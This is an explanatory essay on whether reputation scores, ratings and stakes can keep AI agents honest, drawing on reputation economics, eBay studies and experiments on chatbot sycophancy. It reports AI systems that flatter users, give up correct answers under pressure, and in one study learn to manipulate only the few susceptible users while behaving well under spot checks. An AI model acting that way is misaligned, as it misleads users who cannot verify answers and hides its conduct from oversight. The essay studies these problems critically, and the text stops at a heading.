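# Reputation and Stakes as Incentives for Honest AI Agents

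## How reputation is supposed to make honesty pay

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that acts for someone. Agents may answer questions, give advice, sell goods, or complete tasks such as writing code. The people who deal with them often cannot check the result. For example, someone who asks an agent whether two medicines interact usually does so because she does not know.

Reputation is an old answer to this problem. Customers stop dealing with a seller who cheats, so sellers have a reason to be honest. Software developers have begun to build reputation systems for AI agents. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes one example, ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, with public registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation.

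Reputation affects two kinds of dishonesty differently. Deceptive selling means misleading a buyer for gain, as when an agent advertises a battery life of twelve hours though its records show eight. The buyer finds out and has every reason to complain. Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism, as when an agent praises a weak business plan because its author is plainly fond of it. That user leaves happy and may give the agent a five-star rating.

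Designers have three main tools. A reputation score is a public summary of an agent's past conduct that others use to decide whether to deal with it. With rated task completion, someone judges each finished job, and the judgment affects the agent's pay or its chance of further work. A stake is money that an agent or reviewer deposits and can lose for misconduct. All three depend on what the judge measures. An approval rating records how satisfied a user was, whether or not the answer was right. To produce an accuracy score, someone has to check outcomes later and compare them with the agent's claims. An agent that flatters users can get high approval ratings and a low accuracy score from the same conversations.

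### What a buyer can find out, and when

Sellers usually know more about their goods than buyers do, and reputation helps only to the extent that buyers eventually learn what the sellers knew. Buyers don't need reputation to judge qualities they can inspect before paying, such as the colour of a shirt or the size of a screen. Economists call goods of this sort search goods. Buyers learn about other qualities by using the goods. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the taste of a hamburger and the petrol mileage of a car as examples, and follows the economist Phillip Nelson in calling such qualities "experience" characteristics. A seller can cheat a given buyer once about these qualities, but the buyer learns from it and can warn others.

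The buyer of a credence good cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Repairs and medical diagnoses are the usual examples. A patient who recovers does not know whether the treatment cured her or she would have recovered anyway.

Users can quickly discover some faults in an AI agent's work but may never discover others. They usually find out within minutes if code crashes, but code with a hidden security flaw may run for years, and a user who takes an agent's advice on a contract may never learn that a clause was worse than the agent claimed. A single product can also have some features that are easier to judge than others. A laptop buyer sees the screen in the shop, learns the battery life within a week and may never learn how secure the machine is.

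### The condition for honesty

To isolate the effect of reputation, Klein and Leffler assumed that no government enforces promises about quality, that managers care only about wealth, and that buyers share information so freely that a firm which cheats one customer loses all of them the next period. They showed that competition does not keep sellers honest even under these favourable conditions. In a perfectly competitive market, the price of a high-quality good just covers the cost of making it, so an honest seller earns no extra profit that it would lose by cheating. The seller does better to make the cheap version, charge the high price once, and lose its customers. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than the cheap version is worth, so the high-quality version disappears from the market.

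A price above cost can give sellers a reason to stay honest, because cheating would end the steady profit they earn. Klein and Leffler found this idea in Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than workmen of equal or greater ingenuity because customers had to trust them with precious metals. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added that the same premium repays sellers for the cost of building a good name.

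A short calculation captures the argument. Let h be the profit an honest seller makes each period, and g the extra profit, on top of h, from cheating once. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one dollar earned next period. Let p be the probability that buyers detect the cheating, in which case they never return. A seller who gets caught loses every later period's honest profit, which is worth d·h + d²·h + d³·h and so on, a series that sums to d·h/(1 − d). The loss comes only with probability p, so honesty pays when

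p × d × h / (1 − d) ≥ g

Suppose h is 4, g is 6 and d is 0.9. The future honest profits are then worth 0.9 × 4 / 0.1 = 36. If buyers catch one cheat in five (p = 0.2), the expected loss from cheating is 7.2, which exceeds the gain of 6, so honesty pays. If they catch only one in ten, the expected loss falls to 3.6 and cheating pays. The expected loss equals the gain when buyers catch one cheat in six.

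The result is the same if the seller cheats repeatedly. A seller who cheats every period until caught can expect a total of about 35.7 when p is 0.2, compared with 40 for permanent honesty. When p is 0.1, the cheat can expect about 52.6, so a modest drop in detection is enough to make cheating more profitable than honesty.

The condition also gives the minimum profit per period that keeps a seller honest. With the same g and d, this is only about 0.67 if cheating is certain to be detected, but 3.33 at p = 0.2 and 6.67 at p = 0.1. Halving the chance of detection doubles the margin that buyers must pay. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working-paper version of the 1983 article, derived a formula that rearranges into this one. He also showed that the necessary premium rises when purchases are infrequent, when buyers take a long time to notice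 quality, and when they revise their opinion of a seller slowly. At low interest rates, a delay of five periods raises the premium roughly fivefold. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, argued that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality only with a lag.

The inequality is simple because it takes a good deal for granted:

- Someone detects the cheating. With a pure credence good p is close to zero, and then no realistic profit margin is enough. The detection has to come from outside the sale, through verification: a test, an audit or a later outcome.
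- The seller keeps its identity. Klein and Leffler stipulate in a footnote that a firm which loses its customers cannot reopen in the same industry under a new name. Where a seller can do so cheaply, it loses only the cost of starting over.
- There is a future to lose. A seller about to leave the market has no later profits at risk, whatever its past record.
- Ratings are truthful. If sellers can buy fake ratings, or if raters reward pleasant answers over correct ones, the profit h goes to the wrong sellers.
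- The seller responds to incentives. Klein and Leffler assumed managers who maximise wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake. That is a serviceable approximation for a firm. For an AI agent it is an open question.

### What happened on eBay

Economists have used the online auction site eBay to measure how much a good record is worth. After each sale, buyer and seller could rate each other positive, neutral or negative. eBay displayed a net score for each user, which was the number of distinct users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran a field experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards whose net score was above 2,000. The dealer prepared matched pairs of postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and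 the other under one of seven new names with no history. He gave every buyer the same service, so the comparison separates the effect of his record from the effect of his conduct.

Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, a little over a dollar on a typical lot. The established name also sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the newcomers. The price result is statistically modest (p = 0.044 on a one-sided test), and part of it may reflect past customers' loyalty, since bidders who had already left feedback for the dealer accounted for 24% of the bidding on his usual account and 11% on the new ones.

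A smaller follow-up fits the theory less well. Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new names one or two negative ratings, then compared them with newcomers with no negatives over 35 further pairs. The negatives had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay, though with 35 pairs the researchers could easily have missed a small one. Buyers had good reason to care, because in earlier eBay data, sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings and a spotless record drew a complaint or a neutral rating in 0.71% of sales, and those with one earlier blemish in 2.50%. The researchers suspect that most buyers never opened the detailed record and saw only the net score, which a single negative barely changes.

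Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that a first negative rating did hurt weekly sales, which had been growing by 5% and then shrank by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. The two studies measured different things, since sales over time depend on what the seller does as well as on what buyers think. The way eBay displays ratings may also matter. Resnick and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same research, in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began showing it in 2003.

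Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than over their careers as a whole. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, give the increase as 44%. The condition predicts this for a seller with no future on the site, because the left-hand side falls to zero and any gain from cheating is worth taking. But the increase does not prove that sellers planned to cheat and then leave, because a seller whose business is failing for other reasons may ship late, collect complaints and then give up.

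So a good record earned sellers something on eBay, and they behaved worse when the record was about to lose its value. Resnick and colleagues could not say whether 8.1% is enough to keep a postcard dealer honest, because they did not know how much a dealer could make by cheating or how many times he could cheat before his reputation collapsed.

### Where an AI agent differs from a postcard dealer

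An eBay dealer who cheats is also the one who loses customers. With an AI agent, this connection between cheating and bearing the loss can fail in several places.

An agent's reputation is attached to its name, but its behaviour depends on its model and instructions. An owner can retrain the model behind a trusted name, or replace it overnight, and the name keeps a good record earned by a system that no longer exists. An owner can also run the same model under many names. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that firms may deploy copies of one agent both internally and across an industry, so the copies make the same mistakes together. Buyers who see a bad score for one copy have no warning about the others unless they know that the copies share a model.

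Ordinary platforms can suspend an account, demand a verified bank card or sue a company, but an agent on an open network may have no verified person behind it. Gatta and colleagues argue that whoever controls such an agent can easily abandon a damaged identity and return under a new one. Hadfield and Koh write that AI agents do not yet have the registration systems that tie a person or firm to a legal identity. They discuss making a registered human or company responsible for everything an agent does, but note that the law rarely holds people liable for conduct they could neither foresee nor control. They also consider giving agents legal personhood, with assets of their own that a court could seize.

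When an agent's score falls or it forfeits a stake, its owner loses money, but the language model stays the same unless somebody retrains it, rewrites its instructions or gives it a record of what happened. In their simulated market, Lei and colleagues gave the sellers, which all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a record of past profits, sales and ratings in each new round. An agent without such a record would make the same false claim the next day, however large the fine.

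Even an owner who wants an honest agent may not get one. Hadfield and Koh compare training a model to writing a contract that cannot cover every case. Developers reward the behaviour they manage to specify, but cannot be sure what the resulting system is optimising. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence against the idea that language models have stable preferences that anyone can reliably steer. An owner may therefore face the full penalty in the inequality, do everything the theory expects of a profit-seeking firm, and still run an agent that misleads customers.

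## What people reward when they rate AI answers

An approval rating gives an agent's owner a reason to be honest only if users rate accurate answers above inaccurate ones. Chatbots are a good test of this because developers have collected ratings of their answers for years. Developers can also retrain a chatbot on its ratings, so what users reward shapes how it behaves.

### Training on approval

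In the usual procedure, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined a large set of human comparisons of AI answers and found that matching the user's views was one of the features that best predicted which answer people chose. People and preference models also sometimes chose a persuasive answer that endorsed a mistake over a correct answer.

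In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on feedback from simulated users, played by other language models, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users whose feedback rewarded it. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so checking a few ordinary conversations would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

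The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in late April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI did not say how much of the change in behaviour came from the thumbs data, which weakens the episode as evidence about ratings.

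### A chatbot that takes your side

Since then, several groups have run experiments in which people talk to more and less sycophantic versions of the same model and rate them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They first measured how often ordinary chatbots take the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but 11 models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

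In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. Some talked to a version instructed to endorse what they had done, and others to a version instructed to disapprove of it. People who talked to the endorsing version rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They also trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. They were about 25% more convinced they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

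Nobody established who was right in those conflicts, so the live chats provide little evidence about whether people reward accuracy. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, tested this more directly. Participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. As before, the community had found the writer in the wrong in each dispute. Participants did not know the community's verdict, and they preferred replies that contradicted it. A warm, chatty style did not measurably change how much a reply swayed their judgment of the dispute. People rated a reply higher when told that a human had written it, but a sycophantic reply swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

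Participants seem to have struggled to recognise the endorsement as flattery. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people used words such as "objective" and "fair" to describe the model about equally often whether it had endorsed or disapproved. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said in a Stanford article (2026) that users know models flatter them. This general awareness is evidently not enough to make people mark down a flattering answer when they get one.

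The 13% figure needs careful interpretation because the two versions had opposite instructions. According to the preprint, one had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A model that condemns everyone who consults it is no more honest than one that endorses everyone. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, and report that in practice people often read neutral replies as approval. They also checked that their endorsing version took the user's side about as often as commercial chatbots do. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer something like an ordinary chatbot to one that disapproves of them, but not how they would respond to one that judged each case on its merits.

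### Less agreeable than the default, and more

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to reconsider. The "soft-sycophantic" version opened with agreement and raised any doubts gently. The "hard-sycophantic" version was told never to say users were wrong and to back down whenever they objected.

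The researchers first put the four versions through standard tests. One used general-knowledge questions with no user opinion. In another, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answer and argued for an alternative, and the researchers recorded whether the model's final answer was still correct. In a third, they asked for feedback on pieces of work, with and without a remark that the user really liked the piece, and had another model judge which feedback was more positive. A version that ignored the remark would score about 50% on this test.

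| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Still correct after repeated challenges | More positive feedback when the user likes the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 94.7% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 91.6% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 90.4% |

The instructions changed how readily the model gave up a correct answer but not what it knew, since all four versions did about equally well on neutral questions. The default version was already quite sycophantic. It gave up many correct answers under pressure, and its feedback shifted with a user's enthusiasm at least as much as feedback from the two versions designed to please.

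Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They rated the conversations on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with the default's 4.41, and 3.73 for trust, compared with the default's 4.26. All three gaps were statistically significant. The default and the two sycophantic versions got similar ratings, even though one of the sycophantic versions ended the challenge test with the right answer less than one time in ten.

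Naveed and Fain point out that their experiment cannot show whether users would prefer a less accurate answer to a more accurate one, because the participants never saw the test questions or the errors, and the topics they discussed have no agreed right answer. Their instructions also told the objective version to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, while telling both sycophantic versions to be warm. Some people may have marked the objective version down for being curt rather than for being honest.

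Another possible reason is that the objective version lowered more people's confidence in their opinions. Participants reported lower confidence after 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the default, though the overall difference among the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Losing unjustified confidence can be good, but it is rarely pleasant, and participants rated the conversation immediately afterwards.

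In a separate study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback. The drafts improved by about 0.3 points on average, and the final quality did not differ detectably between versions. Complaining about the wrong headphones or a noisy neighbour may be too easy a task for candid criticism to help much. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more agreeable assistant always does a worse job.

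### When a better decision pays

Participants showed no preference for extra flattery from a chatbot in an experiment where most decisions could affect their pay. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill, investing in a fund, and choosing how much money to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after a few minutes with one of two chatbots. One was designed to resemble ordinary consumer products. The other, more sycophantic version differed only in an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and in their reasons for it.

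Even the ordinary version was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% favoured the way the participant was already leaning, and the added instruction increased this to 77%. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future task. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave people a small reason to answer truthfully.

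People liked the chatbot slightly less when it was more sycophantic. On five-point scales, ratings of usefulness fell by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03, from averages of about 3.5. The share who wanted the same chatbot again fell by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 65%. This last result is weakly significant (p below 0.10), and all three effects are tiny. But the experiment included about 10,000 conversations, so the estimates nearly rule out an overall preference for more sycophancy.

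Which model participants used affected their ratings more. Half the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, and participants didn't know which they had. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher for usefulness and 0.12 higher for enjoyment, and the share of people who wanted to use it again was more than five percentage points higher. So ratings can reflect real differences between models, at least when users have a task to complete and some sense of whether they are getting help.

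Added sycophancy made the chatbot less helpful but lowered its usefulness ratings only slightly. On tasks with a correct answer, people who consulted the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who decided alone. The more sycophantic version reduced errors by less, although the difference between the two versions was not always significant. It also left people more certain that they had decided well. People who feel surer after getting less help can't easily judge that help, which may explain the small drop in ratings.

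Conlon and Schwardmann also asked whether developers are making their models more sycophantic over time, as one would expect if users kept rewarding sycophancy. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. But the trend in sycophancy since 2024 was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.136), and none of the 54 models was as sycophantic as the version with the added instruction.

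A newer comparison suggests that developers have a good deal of freedom here. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a model's support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent belief in it. They wrote prompts about 349 claims, in versions that sounded sceptical, neutral or convinced, taking care not to include new evidence. Judge models then estimated, as a probability, how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. For each claim, the researchers fitted a straight line:

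log-odds(reply) = a + b × log-odds(prompt)

The log-odds of a probability c is the logarithm of c/(1 − c). On this scale, going from 50% to 80% is the same distance as going from 20% to 50%. The score is 100 times the average slope b. A model that ignores the user's opinion scores 0.

Among flagship models in August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A score of 28 corresponds to a slope of 0.28. At that slope, if GLM-5.2 would rate a claim 50% likely when the user sounds neutral, it would rate the claim about 60% likely when the user sounds 80% sure. The wide range of scores suggests that approval ratings do not force every developer towards the same level of agreement.

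Scores rose for every model when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted instead of discussing it. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19, and the flagships' scores ranged from 17 to 70. This is especially worrying for AI agents, since people mostly give them tasks. A user who asks for a finished plan and gets one may be pleased with it and never learn that the agent could have questioned the premise.

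### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement between the studies disappears when their chatbots are ordered by how agreeable they were. Cheng and colleagues compared a disapproving chatbot with one about as agreeable as a commercial product, and people preferred the agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann made a typical product more agreeable, and people liked it slightly less. Naveed and Fain tested both changes in one experiment. Approval rose from the objective version to the default, but making the chatbot more agreeable than the default had no detectable effect. All three results fit a pattern in which approval rises as a chatbot becomes less critical, then levels off near the agreeableness of existing products.

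Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have tuned their models to the amount of validation users like best. If so, approval ratings would keep chatbots about as sycophantic as they are now, rather than making them ever more flattering, and a developer who made a model noticeably more candid would get lower ratings. The current level of sycophancy is still a problem, since the default version in Naveed and Fain's tests gave up many correct answers under pressure.

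The tasks differed as well. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend has her self-image at stake and no correct answer to check against, while someone estimating a tax bill for a bonus mainly wants the right number. When Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could say which tasks they wanted a chatbot for, they asked for it more often in tasks with a correct answer and less often in moral ones. The researchers caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions involving a person's identity or ego.

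People's comments outside the laboratory also suggest that they want different things at different times. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Many users complained about flattery. One had tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately weak startup ideas, and it approved of them all. Others put the same question to several chatbots, or noticed that the answer changed with the phrasing. But some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation wanted affirmation. The researchers found this material by searching for words related to sycophancy, so it can't show how common either attitude is. Users usually detected flattery because they already knew the answer or checked it elsewhere, and most people who ask for advice do neither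 before they rate it.

Payment may also affect how people rate answers, though no experiment has isolated its effect. The paid tasks gave people a reason to value good advice over pleasant advice, but they also differed from the policy discussions and personal conflicts in subject, length and model. Conlon and Schwardmann never offered a version less sycophantic than the default. Nobody knows whether people paid for good decisions would still give lower ratings to a candid chatbot. This is probably the most useful thing to find out for a reputation system.

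The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Naveed and Fain asked whether the model had treated the participant's viewpoint respectfully, and a model that argues with people will score badly on that almost by definition. It has a better chance on a question about usefulness. But wording cannot explain the whole result, because the same participants also rated how far they trusted the model's information and reasoning, and the objective version scored below the default there too.

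All these figures are averages, and training on ratings can exploit users who differ from the average. The 1.5-point drop in demand is across the whole sample, which may include a minority who love being flattered. In Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, models learned to manipulate even when only a few users rewarded it, provided the models could recognise those users. A company that personalises its chatbot from each user's feedback could therefore end up with a candid assistant for most people and a sycophantic one for those who reward it, while its average ratings looked healthy.

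### What an approval rating can measure

When users rate an answer, they can judge well whether the chatbot understood the request, whether the explanation was clear and whether the tone was acceptable. If they can test the answer right away, their rating also partly reflects its accuracy. Otherwise they can only rate how accurate the answer seems, and an answer that confirms what they already think will usually seem accurate.

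The experiments so far have not directly measured what people reward, because none of them varied correctness and agreement separately while people rated the answers. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered a trial that would do so. They plan to have 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions, some on English and mathematics and others on politically charged facts about groups in American society. After each of 30 questions, participants will see an AI answer and give it up to five stars. The computer will randomise whether the AI answer is correct and whether it agrees with the participant's, so that every combination occurs.

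Half the participants learn the correct answer before they rate, and the other half only afterwards. Ratings made without the answer resemble the ones developers collect in practice, while ratings made with it show whether people still like agreement when they know the AI was wrong. If the preference for agreement disappears, people were mistaking agreement for accuracy, and better information would fix the ratings. If it survives, some people want agreement for its own sake, and telling them the answer won't help.

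A rough calculation shows how much could depend on what users find out. Take the questions that a user gets wrong, and compare an agent that endorses the mistake with one that corrects it. Suppose that a user who never learns the truth gives 4.4 stars to the agent that agreed and 3.8 to the one that corrected her, close to the average satisfaction scores for the default and objective versions in Naveed and Fain's study. Suppose that a user who learns the truth before rating does the reverse, only more harshly, with 1 star for the agent that agreed and 4.4 for the one that corrected her. If q is the share of mistakes that users discover in time, the flatterer gets the higher average whenever

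0.6 × (1 − q) > 3.4 × q

which is the case when q is below 0.15. The star values are invented for the example, and gentler users would raise the threshold. If a discovered flatterer got 2 stars instead of 1, it would be 0.20.

On these numbers, approval ratings would rank the two agents correctly when faults in the work usually show up quickly, even though users enjoy being agreed with. For credence goods, where q is close to zero, the ratings would favour the flatterer. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because a larger sample would only make the flatterer's lead more certain.

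## Why a reputation for accuracy can reward agreement

If approval ratings favour flatterers, asking users to rate accuracy instead of satisfaction may not fix the problem, because users who can't check an answer tend to judge its accuracy by what they already believe. Economists have shown that an adviser who wants to seem accurate may then shift its advice towards the audience's opinion, even if the audience is perfectly rational and wants only the truth.

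### Why agreement looks like competence

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) develops this argument in the case of newspapers and broadcasters. In one example, a newspaper has a story that scientists have achieved cold fusion. If it prints the story, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the newspaper has poor sources or poor judgment. A newspaper that wants readers' trust therefore has a reason to hold the story back, even if it believes the story.

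A reader who is fairly sure of the truth is right to think a source that contradicts her is more likely to be inaccurate, because inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones do. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1979 experiment in which people rated studies of whether the death penalty deters crime as more convincing and better done when the results supported their own views. They point out that rational judgment of a source whose accuracy is uncertain explains this result as well as the common explanation, that people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed.

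### A worked example

We can illustrate their model with invented numbers. A user asks an AI adviser whether A or B is true, and she thinks A is 80% likely. Half of all advisers are perfect, meaning they always know the truth and report it. The other half are ordinary, and their information points to the right answer 85% of the time. She can't tell which kind she has, so she starts out 50% confident that her adviser is perfect.

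The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The user expects every adviser to report whatever its information points to.
- An ordinary adviser cares only about its reputation, which here means the user's confidence that it is perfect. Each percentage point is worth the same to it.
- The adviser also starts from the view that A is 80% likely.
- The chance that the truth comes out later does not depend on what the adviser said.

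Suppose an ordinary adviser's information points to B. Either B is true and the information is right (0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17), or A is true and the information is wrong (0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12). The adviser should therefore give B a probability of 0.17 / 0.29, or 58.6%, which makes B its honest best guess, though not a confident one.

Now suppose that nobody ever checks. The user knows that perfect advisers say A 80% of the time, because A is true that often. Honest ordinary advisers say A less often, in 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of cases. Since she began with equal numbers of each kind, her confidence that the adviser is perfect becomes

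after A: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.71) = 53.0%

after B: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.29) = 40.8%

Saying A earns the adviser 12.2 points more than saying B, although it believes B.

If the truth always comes out, a wrong answer proves that the adviser is ordinary, and its reputation falls to zero. After a right answer the user's confidence is 1 / (1 + 0.85) = 54.1%, because perfect advisers are always right and ordinary ones are right 85% of the time. An adviser whose information points to B can then expect

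from saying A: 0.414 × 54.1% = 22.4%

from saying B: 0.586 × 54.1% = 31.7%

Honesty is now worth 9.3 points. If the truth comes out with probability c, the adviser compares the two effects, and honesty pays when

9.3 × c ≥ 12.2 × (1 − c)

This holds when c is about 57% or higher. An adviser whose information points to A has no such conflict, since A is both its best guess and the popular answer.

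### What happens below the threshold

If users check less often than this, the assumption that everyone reports honestly breaks down. A rational user would realise that ordinary advisers say A too often, and would give them less credit for it. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that slanting continues until agreement no longer earns extra credit. With no checking at all, ordinary advisers end up saying A as often as perfect ones do, which is 80% of the time instead of 71%. To get there, they say A in 31% of the cases where their information points to B. (Without checking, other outcomes are also possible. This one loses the least information, and it is the one that the model approaches as checking becomes very rare.)

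Slanting has little effect on the ordinary adviser's overall accuracy, which falls from 85% to 83.4%. But when the truth is B, so the user is leaning the wrong way, the adviser reports B only 59% of the time instead of 85%. Slanting therefore harms the users who most need correcting, and the adviser's average accuracy would hardly show it.

The adviser gains nothing from slanting either. The user allows for the slant on average, so both answers leave her confidence at 50%. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that when slanting persists and high-quality firms are rare, a rule forcing firms to report honestly would make the firms better off and their customers no worse off. A firm can't achieve this by reporting honestly on its own, because customers who don't expect honesty would take its reports as a sign of bad information.

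Slanted advice can still be useful. In the model, an adviser saying B is still evidence that B is true, since advisers say it more often when it is. This may help explain why advice from Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbots moved people away from their initial leanings on average, which most of the experts they surveyed failed to predict. A more sycophantic version moved people less.

### How much checking is enough

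The threshold rises steeply with the user's confidence. The figures below keep everything else in the example the same.

| User's confidence in A | Ordinary adviser's confidence in B when its information points to B | Checking needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 9% |
| 70% | 71% | 23% |
| 80% | 59% | 57% |
| 84% | 52% | 88% |

Above 85%, no amount of checking gets an ordinary adviser to say B, because it thinks A is more likely even when its own information favors B. This is partly because it has to choose one answer. An adviser that could state a probability could pass on what it knew, if it were rewarded for stating the right one.

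Part of the steep rise comes from assuming that the adviser shares the user's starting view. If the adviser starts at 50–50 instead, it is 85% sure of B once its information points to B, and the threshold for a user who is 80% confident falls from 57% to 24%. The threshold also falls, to about 12%, if ordinary advisers share the user's starting view but their information is right 95% of the time instead of 85%. So 57% is not an estimate of how much checking real AI systems need.

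The effect of checking also depends on which answers get checked. People probably scrutinise an answer more closely when it contradicts them, and in the example this makes agreement even safer. An ordinary adviser who says B has an expected reputation of 40.8% if nobody checks and 31.7% if somebody does, because checking may expose it as ordinary. Checking only the agreeable answers works much better. The user would have to check about 40% of them, which is 30% of all answers, compared with 57% of all answers if they checked both kinds equally often.

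Gentzkow and Shapiro expect less slant where outcomes are concrete and arrive quickly, as with weather and sports forecasts, and more in reports on foreign wars or the effects of tax policy. They cite evidence that local sports columnists do not excessively favour the home team when they predict results. This is a fairly good test, because fans presumably enjoy optimistic predictions. On matters of taste, such as whether a poem is moving, no later event reveals the right answer, so c is zero and checking can't help.

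In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a competitor that knows the truth can expose a slanted report, which makes slanting riskier. They found that television coverage of George W. Bush and Al Gore before the 2000 American election was more even-handed in more competitive markets, though such markets may differ in other ways. They also show that adding outlets may not reduce slant if one company owns them all. Similarly, asking several copies of the same AI model probably won't help much, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

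Users may do better if they ask two different chatbots and pick the better answer. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who must choose between an expert who knows the truth and a "quack" who knows nothing. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, and the judge has a rough idea of it. If only one answer fits what she knows, she picks that one. If both fit, she has no evidence about which speaker is the expert and could toss a coin. If she did, the quack would do best with a moderate answer, which is more likely to fit whatever she knows, so he would again have an incentive to move towards what the audience expects.

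In the best outcome for the judge, she leans towards the more extreme answer when both fit her own information. This offsets the greater risk that she can rule out an extreme answer, so the expert does best by telling the truth. If her own information can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, she picks the expert about 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to chatbots that developers train on side-by-side comparisons.

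The result shows that comparison can support honesty, but the judge has to know something herself and favour the less expected of two plausible answers. The human raters whose choices Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed tended instead to choose answers that matched the user's views. When Hörner and Onuchic relax some of their simplifying assumptions, they find that the quack may give safer and more sycophantic answers, although the expert still tells the truth.

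### Yes-men

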